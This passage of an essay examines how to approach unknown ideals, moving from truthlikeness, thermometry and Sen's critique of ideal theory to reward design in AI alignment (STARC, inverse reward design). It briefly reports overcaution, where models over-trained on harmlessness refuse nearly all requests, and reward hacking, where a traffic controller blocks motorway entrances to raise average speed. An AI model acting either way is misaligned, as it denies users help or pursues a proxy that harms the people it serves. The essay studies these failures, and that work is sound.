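Christiano's description is more exact than Yudkowsky's, since it leaves no choice open once someone has supplied the data, the programming language and the environment. But it can still define the wrong thing, because a short program might match all the recordings of a person's brain and behave quite differently from that person after a thousand years of simulated thought. And, as with Kolmogorov complexity, there is no general way to confirm that a program is the shortest one that fits. People can already take a more limited and less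 exact approach by giving someone more time, more facts and better assistance, seeing how her judgements change, and testing whether a model predicts her decisions in cases that were not used to build it.

### When the corrections get smaller

Suppose a panel of doctors meets every month to revise its standard for a good summary, and the revisions get smaller each time. The smaller revisions don't necessarily mean that the panel is close to the standard it would reach after unlimited reflection.

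The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on shows why this doesn't follow. After a million terms, the total is about 14.39, and the next term adds less than a millionth. But the total will eventually pass any number, because the third and fourth terms together add more than a half, and so do the next four terms, the eight after those, and every later group twice as long as the last. The total passes 20 after about 272 million terms.

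In the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, by contrast, each term is half the one before, and the remaining distance to 2 always equals the last term added. If every correction is at most half as large as the previous one, all future corrections together cannot exceed the latest. But relying on this limit requires knowing that the pattern will continue. For the calculation based on the gas formula, physicists know this from the formula itself. The doctors have only a record of past meetings, and one good argument next month could overturn a standard that has been stable for years.

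Even a process that is certain to converge can converge on the wrong value. Suppose the tea in a cup is at 60 degrees and three thermometers read 61, 62 and 66. Their average is 63. If someone adjusts each thermometer halfway towards the average, they read 62, 62.5 and 64.5, and the average is still 63. After ten rounds, the highest and lowest readings differ by about 0.005 of a degree, and all three are about 3 degrees too high. The adjustments nearly eliminate the disagreement but don't change the average error. Similarly, a panel of doctors who keep moving towards each other's opinions may be reducing their disagreement without reducing their average error.

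Iteration removes only the errors that its steps respond to. Chang gives an example from Fahrenheit's experiments with mixtures, in which the vessel's temperature affected the result. Suppose the liquids alone would reach 70 degrees, and the vessel counts for a fifth of the total. If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the mixture comes to 66. If the experimenter repeats the test with the vessel at 66, the mixture comes to 69.2, and then to 69.84, so the error from the vessel shrinks towards zero. But if the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, the readings will approach 72 instead of 70, however many times the experimenter repeats the test.

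### What thermometry had that reflection may lack

Physicists had ways to find errors that repeating a measurement does not remove. The ends of the scale did not depend on opinion, because physical events such as the melting of ice fixed them. Regnault could check his instruments against one another, and many of their readings differed. Thomson's definition came from a theory about heat and work, which people could test with engines and flowing gases as well as with thermometers.

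In the late eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded. According to NYU's slides, Chang concludes that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. That agreement still gave them some support, because there is no obvious reason for measurements based on cooling and on the expansion of air to be wrong by the same amount.

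In moral reflection, people use their judgements to correct those same judgements. Elgin thinks that philosophy makes progress by iteration, but accepts that philosophers have no device to build and need another criterion for judging one version of a concept better than another. Her example is John Locke's account of what makes someone the same person over time. Locke rejected "the same physical matter" because people grow and lose weight without becoming someone else. Judgements about such cases work like instrument readings, which a theory could fail to match. But if everyone who judges the cases makes the same mistake, a theory that fits all their judgements will contain it too.

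Tal doubts that iteration can correct well-being questionnaires as it corrected measures of physical quantities. Whether a questionnaire measures the right thing is partly an ethical question, and the answer may differ from one context to another. Two groups may disagree about what a good life is without either having made an error that a better instrument would reveal.

Reflection is still partly open to outside evidence. Coin tosses can show that people are wrong to believe tails is due, and patients' results can show a doctor that a short summary doesn't tell her enough. Such evidence can correct the factual beliefs behind a value, but it can't settle a disagreement that remains when people accept the same facts.

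For those, an organiser could at least test whether reflection leads to consistent results, by dividing the doctors into groups that cannot talk to each other and giving each group the same arguments in a different order. If the groups reached different standards, either they had not reflected for long enough or reflection has no single outcome. If they reached the same standard, neither the order of the arguments nor pressure from other groups could explain the agreement, though a bias that all doctors share still could.

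## Ranking imperfect candidates without the ideal

Doctors who can't agree on what makes a good summary may still have to choose between two of them. Similarly, physicists think Einstein's theory of gravity is better than Newton's, although they don't have the true theory to compare them with and many expect Einstein's to turn out false too. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted people to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's, even if it isn't true.

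### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

*Truthlikeness* is how close a claim or theory is to the whole truth about some question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. The claim that there are nine planets is false, but much closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion. Truthlikeness also differs from probability. "There are zero or more planets" is certain to be true, but it is so uninformative that the false claim "there are nine" seems closer to the whole truth.

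In the 1960s Popper proposed a definition of what makes one theory closer to the truth than another, based on their consequences. "There are nine planets" has the true consequence that there are fewer than a hundred, and the false consequence that there are more than eight. Popper counted theory A as closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, has no false consequences that B lacks, and either has an extra true consequence or avoids one of B's false ones.

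In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two steps.

Suppose A and B are both false, and A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has some false consequence f, so it implies the falsehood "t and f". B does not imply "t and f", because it does not imply t. A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks, so it is not closer to the truth by Popper's definition. For example, "there are nine planets" implies the truth that there are fewer than a hundred, which "there are nine billion" does not. But it also implies the falsehood that there are more than eight and fewer than a hundred, which "there are nine billion" does not imply either.

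The other way for A to do better is to avoid a false consequence g that B has. In standard logic, "if f then g" is true here because f is false. B implies it because B implies g. A does not, because A implies f and would then imply g as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and A again fails to be closer. In the planet example, "if there are more than eight planets, there are more than a hundred" is true because there are not more than eight. It follows from "there are nine billion" but not from "there are nine".

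Popper considered counting only a theory's true consequences. Some false theories would then rank above others, but adding any claim that did not already follow from a false theory would also improve it. For example, "there are nine planets, and they are all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

### Counting mistakes about the weather

Tichý instead proposed measuring how closely the world described by a theory resembles the actual world. In his example, the weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Suppose it is actually hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather has one error, cold, dry and windy has two, and cold, dry and still has three. Counting errors ranks the forecasts as most people would expect, which Popper's definition could not do.

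Each of these forecasts specifies all three facts. It is less clear how to score a forecast that leaves something open, such as "cold and dry". One option is to average over the possibilities it allows. "Cold, dry and windy" has two mistakes and "cold, dry and still" has three, so "cold and dry" scores 2.5. That makes it closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still".

The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that gives more credit for being specific. It takes the number of mistakes in the best possibility the forecast allows, adds the total number of mistakes in all the possibilities it allows, and halves the sum. "Cold and dry" then scores (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5, while "cold, dry and still" scores (3 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3. This reverses the ranking, although both measures count mistakes in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner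 think there is no objective way to choose between such measures. Niiniluoto would settle the choice by reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls used to choose principles of justice.

### The same facts in different terms

Miller raised a deeper objection, which applies even to forecasts that settle every fact. He called weather *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, rainy and windy can work out whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and vice versa. But the number of mistakes in a forecast depends on which set of words we use.

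| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in Miller's terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Logic alone does not favour "hot" and "rainy" over Miller's words. We could call "minnesotan" artificial because it is defined from "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan" and call it artificial for the same reason.

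The problem also arises with numbers. According to *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023), Miller showed in 1975 that the ranking of two theories' predictions by closeness to observation appears to reverse when the problem is transformed into a different mathematical space. A simple reversal can occur when an editor checks medical summaries against a list of correct numbers. Suppose a trial gave a drug to 20 patients and a placebo to another 20. Summary P reports 30 and 20, and Summary Q reports 30 and 10. If the list contains the size of each group, P has one mistake and Q has two. If it contains the total number of patients and the difference between the group sizes, P has two mistakes, because it implies a total of 50 and a difference of 10. Q has only one, because its total of 40 is correct. Both lists contain the same information in ordinary terms.

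One reply to Miller is that only some terms describe real divisions in nature. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would discover which properties are genuine. On this view, forecasters should count mistakes about heat, rain and wind if those are the properties that cause things to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes closeness harder to estimate. If we know only that it is rainy, and rain is one of the right terms, then "cold, rainy and windy" must have one fewer mistake than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the rest of the weather is like. This doesn't follow in Miller's terms. We therefore need evidence about which terms are right as well as about the weather, though we can look for both at once.

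Tichý himself replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. He thought that a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities lie next to it. "Cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth in the ordinary terms, but its supposed translation is three steps away, so the two cannot mean exactly the same thing. This removes the contradiction, but it has a consequence that is hard to accept. Two groups of forecasters could respond to the same weather with forecasts everyone would regard as equivalent, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

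For practical questions, the purpose of the ranking can often settle which terms to use. Someone packing for a holiday needs to know about heat, rain and wind because they determine which clothes will be comfortable. A doctor who wants to know how much data a trial collected should look at the total number of patients. But the purpose is a further part of the description that someone has to supply. It is less clear what would settle the terms when physicists compare two theories of gravity out of curiosity.

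### Estimating closeness to an unknown truth

Popper did not claim that his definition would help anyone find out which theory was closer to the truth. In the passage Johansson quotes, he denies that there is a criterion for applying the concept, just as there is none for truth. Defining closeness and estimating it are separate problems, so a good definition may not help with estimation.

Some philosophers have concluded that the concept is useless. If we can find out the truth, we don't need to know how close our theories are to it, and if we can't, we have no way to measure the distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we can make reasonable estimates of quantities we cannot observe. Nobody can see a bent coin's exact chance of landing heads, but after many tosses people can estimate it well. Niiniluoto proposed estimating truthlikeness in the same way. For each possible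 truth, we work out how close the candidate would be if that were the actual truth, multiply by how probable that truth is given the evidence, and add up the results:

expected closeness of A = sum over all i of (probability of Tᵢ × closeness of A to Tᵢ)

Here T₁, T₂ and so on are the admissible targets, and we assume that one of them is correct. The formula uses only a list of possible targets, their probabilities and a measure of closeness, all of which a person can have.

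Suppose the truth is either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and we want to compare guesses of 0 and 5. We'll score each guess by its error rather than its closeness, so lower is now better. The guess of 0 has an error of either 0 or 10, which averages 5, and the guess of 5 always has an error of 5, so they tie. But if we square the errors before averaging, the guess of 0 averages (0 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50 and the guess of 5 averages 25. If we take the square roots of the errors instead, the guess of 0 averages about 1.6 and the guess of 5 about 2.2.

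| Measure | Guess of 0 | Guess of 5 | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Square of the error | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Square root of the error | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so more evidence of the same kind cannot show which row to use. The choice depends on how bad a large error is compared with a small one. If the number is a drug dose and an error of 10 is four times as harmful as an error of 5, the squared error is the right measure. If any error ruins the result and a larger one does little more harm, the square root of the error is closer to what we want. A cautious person might compare the worst cases instead of the averages.

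The example also shows that the guess most likely to be right isn't always the one expected to be closest. The guess of 0 has an even chance of being exactly right and the guess of 5 is certainly wrong, but 5 is still the better guess if large errors are especially bad.

Some rankings don't depend on these choices. If the truth is either 0 or 10, a guess of 5 is better than a guess of 20 by any measure that increases with the size of the error, however probable each truth is. Strong evidence can also settle a comparison that would otherwise depend on the measure. If the probability that the truth is 0 rises to 90 per cent, a guess of 0 is better than a guess of 5 by both expected error (1 compared with 5) and expected squared error (10 compared with 25).

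All these estimates assume that the truth is on the list. If the truth is 100, both guesses are far off and 5 is slightly better, but neither the formula nor the probabilities would show this. Even correct new evidence can make someone's opinion less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that there are either seven planets or a hundred. She learns that there are more than seven and concludes that there are a hundred. Her reasoning is correct, but she ends up further from the truth because eight, the actual number, was not on her list.

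Scores that measure the accuracy of probabilities may ignore how far an answer is from the truth. Suppose one astronomer is certain that there are nine planets and another is certain that there are nine billion. If we apply the Brier score to every possible answer, including vague ones such as "eight or nine", and weight them all equally, both astronomers get the same score. Each is wrong about exactly those answers that include the true number or the astronomer's own wrong number but not both, and there are equally many such answers for each astronomer.

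The philosopher James Joyce defended scores of this type in 1998. He accepted that Kepler, who believed the earth's orbit is an ellipse, was more accurate than Copernicus, who believed it is a circle, although both beliefs are strictly false. But he thought the difference would show up in the other beliefs each one supports. For example, someone who believes the orbit is an ellipse will also believe, correctly, that the earth's distance from the sun changes with the seasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding up the accuracy of all the answers does not produce the right ranking. The planet example shows why, since every false answer comes with the same number of true ones. To rank the astronomers in that example, we also have to use the fact that nine is nearer to eight than nine billion is.

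### Sen's argument against starting with the ideal

When people rank theories by truthlikeness, they define "better" in terms of the truth. Rawls thought perfect justice had a similar role. He argued that political philosophers should start by working out what a perfectly just society would be like, because this gives them the only systematic way to understand more urgent problems of injustice.

The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, arguing in 2006 that knowing the perfect option is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two others. It isn't necessary because people can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world. They can also see that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without knowing what perfect justice is. Rawls would have agreed about slavery, since he treated its injustice as a fixed point that any theory of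 perfect justice has to fit. But he thought the theory was needed to explain such judgements and extend them to harder cases.

Sen also argued that knowing the perfect option would not be enough to rank the others. Two imperfect options may differ from it in different ways, and we cannot learn from a description of the perfect option how much each difference matters. The option that resembles it most may also not be the best one available. Sen pointed out that someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

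A defender of Rawls could object that not every comparison works like comparing mountains. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether 5 or 15 milligrams of a drug is better for a patient, and both too much and too little are harmful. If the best dose is 7 milligrams, 5 is probably better, and if it is 14, 15 probably is, so she seems to need to know the best dose. But she could instead use a trial that gave 5 milligrams to some patients and 15 to others and compared their health. The best dose is the one that does the most for a patient's health, so she can rank the two doses by comparing health directly, without anyone finding the best one.

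Critics of Rawls use the same reasoning to argue that the ideal is redundant. Suppose a philosopher proposes that a perfectly just society has no oppression, and that one society is more just than another if its level of oppression is closer to zero. To apply this rule, he needs a way to tell which of two societies has more oppression. Once he has that, he can rank them without referring to the perfectly just society.

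The redundancy objection is strong wherever people can compare candidates on the qualities that make the ideal good. It does not apply to a thermometer, because one reading of a cup of tea is more accurate than another only if it is nearer to the true temperature. So whether a ranking needs an ideal depends on whether people value closeness to the ideal itself or some quality that the ideal has in the highest degree. Imagining a perfect society can still help a philosopher test his views about oppression, but imagining a terrible one may help just as much.

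### The theory of the second best

The pattern in Sen's wine example also occurs outside matters of taste, whenever one feature is valuable only in combination with another. Suppose a hospital prescribes liquid medicines in teaspoons and measures them in cups marked in teaspoons. Millilitres would be more precise, so the ideal hospital uses them for both prescriptions and cups. The values in the table are invented.

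| Prescriptions | Measuring cups | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Millilitres | Millilitres | 10 |
| Teaspoons | Teaspoons | 6 |
| Millilitres | Teaspoons | 3 |
| Teaspoons | Millilitres | 3 |

A hospital that has changed only its prescriptions resembles the ideal more than one that still uses teaspoons for everything, because it has one of the two ideal features and the other hospital has neither. But it is worth half as much, because its nurses have to convert every dose and sometimes get it wrong.

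In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, known as the *theory of the second best*. A market has to meet several conditions to produce the best possible outcome. If it can't meet one of them, meeting more of the others can make the outcome worse.

For example, suppose a single company makes a chemical and pollutes a river. The value to buyers of one more tonne falls steadily from £100 at the start to zero once they have 100 tonnes. Each tonne costs £20 to make and does £30 of damage to the river, so production is worthwhile until another tonne is worth only £50, which happens at 50 tonnes. In the ideal market, many firms would compete and each would pay for the damage it did, so together they would produce 50 tonnes.

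The actual company has no competitors and does not pay for the damage. It makes the most profit by producing 40 tonnes. The net benefit, which is the value to buyers minus production costs and damage, is £1,200. Suppose the government introduces competition but still lets firms pollute for free. They will produce 80 tonnes, since they can sell that many for at least the £20 it costs to make each one. The last 30 tonnes are worth less to buyers than their production costs and damage combined, so the net benefit falls to £800. If the government instead makes the company pay for the damage but does not introduce competition, the company will produce only 25 tonnes, and the net benefit will be about £938. Either reform alone makes the market more like the ideal but leaves people worse off. Only making both reforms improves on the starting point, raising the net benefit to £1,250.

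A defender of the ideal as a standard can reply that these examples measure resemblance in the wrong way. The ideal hospital is good because patients get the right doses, so we should compare hospitals by how often that happens, not by how many features they share with the ideal. This gives the correct ranking, but the redundancy objection applies again once we can compare hospitals this way.

### Getting stuck at a local peak

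A hospital manager who considers only one change at a time will also miss an improvement. Changing only the prescriptions would reduce the hospital's value from 6 to 3, and so would changing only the cups. She will therefore keep the teaspoons, although changing both the prescriptions and the cups would raise the value to 10.

Political philosophers often describe this problem by picturing a mountain range. A climber who always steps upwards will stop at the top of whichever hill she is on, even if a much higher mountain is nearby. A. John Simmons argued in 2010 that reformers need a long-range aim because the easiest improvement may lead away from the highest peak. Gerald Gaus examined the picture in more detail in 2016. An improvement can also make a later one harder. If the hospital buys thousands of accurate cups marked in teaspoons, doses will improve now, but the manager will have less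 reason to pay for millilitre cups next year.

This is a good objection to making only small changes, but it doesn't refute what Sen said about comparisons. The manager can compare a hospital that uses teaspoons for everything with one that uses millilitres for everything, and see that 10 is more than 6, without knowing that 10 is the highest value any hospital could achieve. She does need to think of the combination first, which she could do by, for example, imagining a perfect hospital or copying a better one in the next town.

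A distant aim may also be risky to pursue. Suppose the manager can change the prescriptions this year but can't change them back, and doesn't know whether she will get the money for new cups. If p is the probability that she gets it, the expected value of starting is 10p + 3(1 − p). This is more than 6 only if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and she can't work out p from an accurate picture of the best hospital.

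Gaus was sceptical about aiming at an ideal society. He thought people understand societies similar to their own much better than very different ones. They may therefore have to choose between an improvement they can be fairly sure about and an ideal they may have misjudged. Simmons's argument is strongest where reformers know both what the ideal society would be like and how likely they are to reach it.

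### Preference-based training as improvement without an ideal

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that developers already improve AI systems the way Sen recommended. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare responses without first having to describe a perfect one. Developers also correct harmful behaviour as they discover it, write policies that mostly list things to avoid, and expect to revise their methods. In the *Philosophy & Technology* version of the article, Pattison concludes that alignment provides "rare, high-stakes evidence against the priority of ideal theory".

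Pattison contrasts this with earlier attempts to make machine learning fair by starting from an ideal. In a perfectly just world, race would not affect whether a person got a loan, so some developers removed race from the data. But the program could still use names, postcodes and other information that often indicates race. The developers also found it harder to detect and correct unfair results without the data on race. Pattison treats this as a case of the second best, because the program resembled one in a just society but could treat people less fairly.

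He also answers the problem of local peaks. He thinks developers are more like people climbing out of a deep pit than people looking for the highest mountain. Many routes lead out of a pit, and the climbers can tell they are making progress without knowing which peak is highest. Early language models readily produced hateful text and dangerous instructions, and training has made later models much better at refusing.

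Pattison is right that an annotator can prefer one medical summary to another without having seen the best one, but she still needs a standard for what counts as better. She may choose one summary if the developers ask which is clearer and the other if they ask which is less likely to mislead a doctor. The standard may itself be a proxy for what people care about.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgements can have, each with a different standard. On the first model, annotators extend the designers' own judgements, so an annotator makes a mistake if she chooses a response the designers would have rejected. On the second, her choice is evidence about some independent fact, such as whether a response is harmful, and both she and the designers can be wrong. On the third, annotators have authority over what the outputs should be. Only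 on this model can their choice create the standard, as the Austrian party's vote determined its chairman. Pattison's argument does not depend on which model is correct, but anyone who wants to know whether training has improved a system has to decide which one is.

Even a perfectly recorded preference may not be the right standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating human preferences as the foundation for what an AI system ought to do. If a doctor prefers a summary of an article because it agrees with her opinion, training a system on her choices will teach it to agree with her. She may then prefer each new version to the one before while learning less about the article.

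One of Pattison's own examples shows how this can go wrong. He reports that a model can stop answering users' questions if developers train it for too long to avoid harm, since refusing to answer is nearly always harmless. He takes this as evidence that such training moves a model away from harm instead of towards an ideal. It is also evidence that "less harmful" was an incomplete standard. A summarising model that refuses every request will never misstate a dose, so it will win every comparison on harmlessness but be useless to doctors. To notice the failure, someone has to judge the model by a different standard, such as whether it helps.

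Training may also create a target that nobody chose, because it pushes the summarising model towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The summary with the highest score might be one that no annotator has seen or would like. Pattison doubts that language models learn a consistent ideal from such training, because their moral judgements vary with the language of the question. This variation is evidence about what the models have learned so far, but it does not show where further training would lead.

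These problems matter least for the worst behaviour. By almost every reasonable standard, refusing to help with a murder is better than giving detailed instructions, so developers can safely make that comparison without settling which standard is correct. Pattison accepts that comparisons may not be enough for planning over long periods, actively promoting people's well-being, or handling deep moral disagreements, and that a theory of the ideal might help there. Reasonable standards are more likely to conflict in such cases, but an ideal would not necessarily resolve the conflict, because people who rank two options differently may also disagree about which option would be perfect.

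## Reward functions and written rules as approximations of intended goals

To train a summarising model, developers have to turn their idea of a good summary into a standard that applies to every summary the model might write. They can write a reward function, or rules in ordinary language for people or language models to apply. Either way, they want the written version to be close to what they intended.

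### When two reward functions are close

A *policy* is a rule for what a system does in each situation. A reward function ranks policies by how much reward they earn on average, and two reward functions with very different numbers can rank them identically. If the intended values of summaries X, Y and Z are 10, 8 and 0, rewards of 100, 80 and 0 differ from these by up to 90 points, but a system trained on them would make the same choices as one trained on the intended values. By contrast, rewards of 0.01, 0.008 and 0 differ by at most 0.02 from rewards of −0.01, −0.008 and 0, but the two sets rank the summaries in opposite orders.

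*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions that avoids this problem. The calculation removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, puts both reward functions on the same scale, and then measures how far apart they are.

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't affect a single choice between summaries, so we can start by subtracting the average. The intended values 10, 8 and 0 average 6, so they become 4, 2 and −6. We then divide by the size of this list (the square root of the sum of its squares), which is about 7.48, to get 0.53, 0.27 and −0.80. Rewards of 100, 80 and 0 give the same three numbers, so their distance from the intended values is zero. The tiny negative rewards give these numbers with the signs reversed, which is the maximum distance, or 1 if we halve distances so that they run from 0 to 1.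 Rewards of 2, 8 and 0 become −0.23, 0.79 and −0.57, at a halved distance of about 0.48.

When a system makes a series of decisions, reward functions can also differ in other ways that don't matter. Suppose the model can open an article's appendix while it works, and the developers add 5 points when it opens the appendix and subtract 5 when it closes it. If the model always has to close the appendix before it finishes, the points cancel and give no policy an advantage. Researchers call this *potential shaping*. If later points count for less than earlier ones, the developers have to adjust the amounts so that they still cancel. Reward functions can also assign different points to chance results but give the same average. If an action has two equally likely results, giving 5 points after either one is the same on average as giving 10 after one and none after the other. STARC removes both kinds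 of difference before it measures the distance between reward functions.

The remaining distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. It also limits *regret*, which is how much worse a choice is than the best available one, by the target's own measure. Suppose a system switches from one policy to another that the written reward ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that

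loss ≤ U × (best − worst) × distance

where the loss, the best policy and the worst policy are all measured by the intended reward. U is a constant that depends on the environment and on the version of STARC. They also prove a bound in the other direction. There is always some switch that the written reward permits and that loses at least L × (best − worst) × distance, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the worst-case loss to be small.

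An earlier distance, EPIC, lacks these guarantees. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, which removes potential shaping from two reward functions and then measures the correlation between them. EPIC does not remove differences that cancel only when averaged over chance results, so it can give a positive distance between rewards that rank every policy alike. It does limit regret, but only relative to the size of the raw rewards. If the best policy earns 10 points and the worst earns 9, losing 1 point is the worst possible result, but it looks negligible beside raw rewards in the thousands that mostly cancel. One advantage of EPIC is that people can calculate it without knowing how the environment responds to the system's actions.

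Skalse and colleagues measured how well the distances correlated with regret on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the most similar version of STARC. They also estimated STARC distances in a simulated task with continuous movement, where the proofs do not strictly apply because they assume a finite number of states and actions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance was 0.90 for a reward function that differed from the original only by potential shaping, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the original was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly but were too inaccurate to give a useful limit on regret.

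Calculating any of these distances requires both reward functions, so nobody can measure how far a written reward is from an intended one that hasn't been written down. Gleave and colleagues accept that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping learned reward functions by similarity and trusting the larger groups more, because several methods have arrived at nearly the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, since all the methods may share an error.

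They also point out that distances can be added. If a reference reward is within 0.05 of the intended one, and a new reward is within 0.10 of the reference, the new one is within 0.15 of the intended one. This is useful when the true reward is available but hard to consult, because someone can establish the figure of 0.05 once and reuse it. If nobody can consult the true reward, nobody can establish that figure.

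Developers more often check a reward function by training a system on it and seeing what the system does. But good behaviour doesn't show that the reward is right. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The system goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

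### Limiting regret without knowing the target

A developer who cannot measure how far her reward function is from the intended reward may still be able to limit her regret. Suppose her function gives summaries X, Y and Z scores of 10, 8 and 0. She trusts the scores for Y and Z, but suspects that X may have scored well only because it looks thorough, in which case its score should be 2. There are two admissible targets, one that gives X a score of 10 and one that gives it a 2.

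| Choice | Regret if the values are 10, 8, 0 | Regret if the values are 2, 8, 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 10 | 8 | 10 |

If she chooses Y, she loses at most 2 points, whichever target is right. If she chooses X, which her own reward function ranks highest, she could lose 6. If she also knew how probable each target was, she could minimise the average regret instead. Y would still be the better choice unless X had more than a 75 per cent chance of really being worth 10.

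This comparison assumes that the two sets of values use the same units. Multiplying the first set by ten doesn't change how it ranks the policies, but choosing Y now risks a regret of 20, while X still risks only 6. We can avoid this problem by dividing each regret by the difference between the best and worst options under the same target. Y then risks 20 per cent of that difference and X risks 75 per cent. But this treats the stakes as equally important under both targets, which may be wrong. If the summaries hardly matter to patients under one target and are a matter of life and death under the other, the developer should not give the two targets equal weight.

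The limit on regret also holds only if the true target is one of those she considered. Suppose Y contains a dangerous dosing error that she has not noticed, and the true values are 10, −40 and 0. Her regret from choosing Y is then 50, not 2. If she had included this possibility, X would have been the safest choice, with a worst-case regret of 6. But if she keeps adding possibilities, every choice will eventually have a very bad worst case, and the method will no longer help her decide.

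She could use evidence about people's preferences to narrow the set, but might then exclude the true target. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied methods that infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. These methods need a model of how people act on their preferences, for example that they usually choose what is best for them. Even when the true reward belongs to a known set, a slightly wrong model of behaviour can make the inferred reward very wrong.

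### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an AI system should treat its written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, instead of as the definition of its goal. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. Her reward function works well on the lawns and dirt paths where she expects the robot to travel. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered, and her reward function gives it no reason to go round.

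They assume that authors tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that Alice writes a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β × intended value of the behaviour it produces in those settings)

where a higher β means that she is better at choosing reward functions. The system works backwards from the function she wrote to what she probably intended.

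Suppose Alice could have written only two reward functions, one that penalises walking on grass and one that does not, and that β is 1. If she wants to protect the grass, the resulting behaviour is worth 5 to her with the penalty and 2 without it, so she would write the penalty with probability e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e²), or about 95 per cent. If she cares only about speed, the behaviour is worth 4 with the penalty and 5 without it, and the probability is about 27 per cent. Seeing the penalty in her reward function therefore raises the odds that she wants to protect the grass, rather than caring only about speed, by a factor of about 3.5.

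The robot cannot learn from the same calculation whether Alice objects to lava. The settings she had in mind contained none, so her reward function would have produced equally good behaviour there either way, and both intentions remain as probable as before. The robot should therefore plan cautiously. If a detour is worth 7 in either case, and the route through the lava is worth 9 if lava is harmless but −100 if it destroys the robot, then taking the detour risks a regret of 2, while crossing the lava risks a regret of 107.

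In simulations, a robot that reasoned this way avoided the lava, even when the designer had not given it a lava detector and it had to work from raw sensor readings. A summarising model could reason the same way about articles that a journal has withdrawn. If the developers tested their reward function only on sound articles, the fact that it does not treat withdrawn ones differently is not evidence that they want the model to summarise those in the usual way.

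To apply the method, a system needs information about which settings the author considered and a list of intentions she might have. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the system can start with a probability for each possible true reward and update it. However, updating cannot recover an intention that started with a probability of zero.

Alice could provide more evidence by writing a separate reward function for each of several environments, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes. The system then treats each function as independent evidence about what she wants. But if Alice forgets in every environment that the robot should not frighten children, her reward functions will all share that error, and adding more of them will make the system more confident without correcting the error.

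The method would also be much less informative if Alice had not adapted her reward function to particular settings. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the written one doesn't depend on the environment where the system will act. This assumption fits a developer who doesn't know how people will use her model. She may have had some settings in mind, but a system can't learn which ones from the environment it is in.

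### Why optimisation finds the errors

*Goodhart's law* states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from traffic control. The average speed of cars is a reasonable measure of how well traffic is flowing, but a system that maximises it could learn to block the entrances to a motorway.

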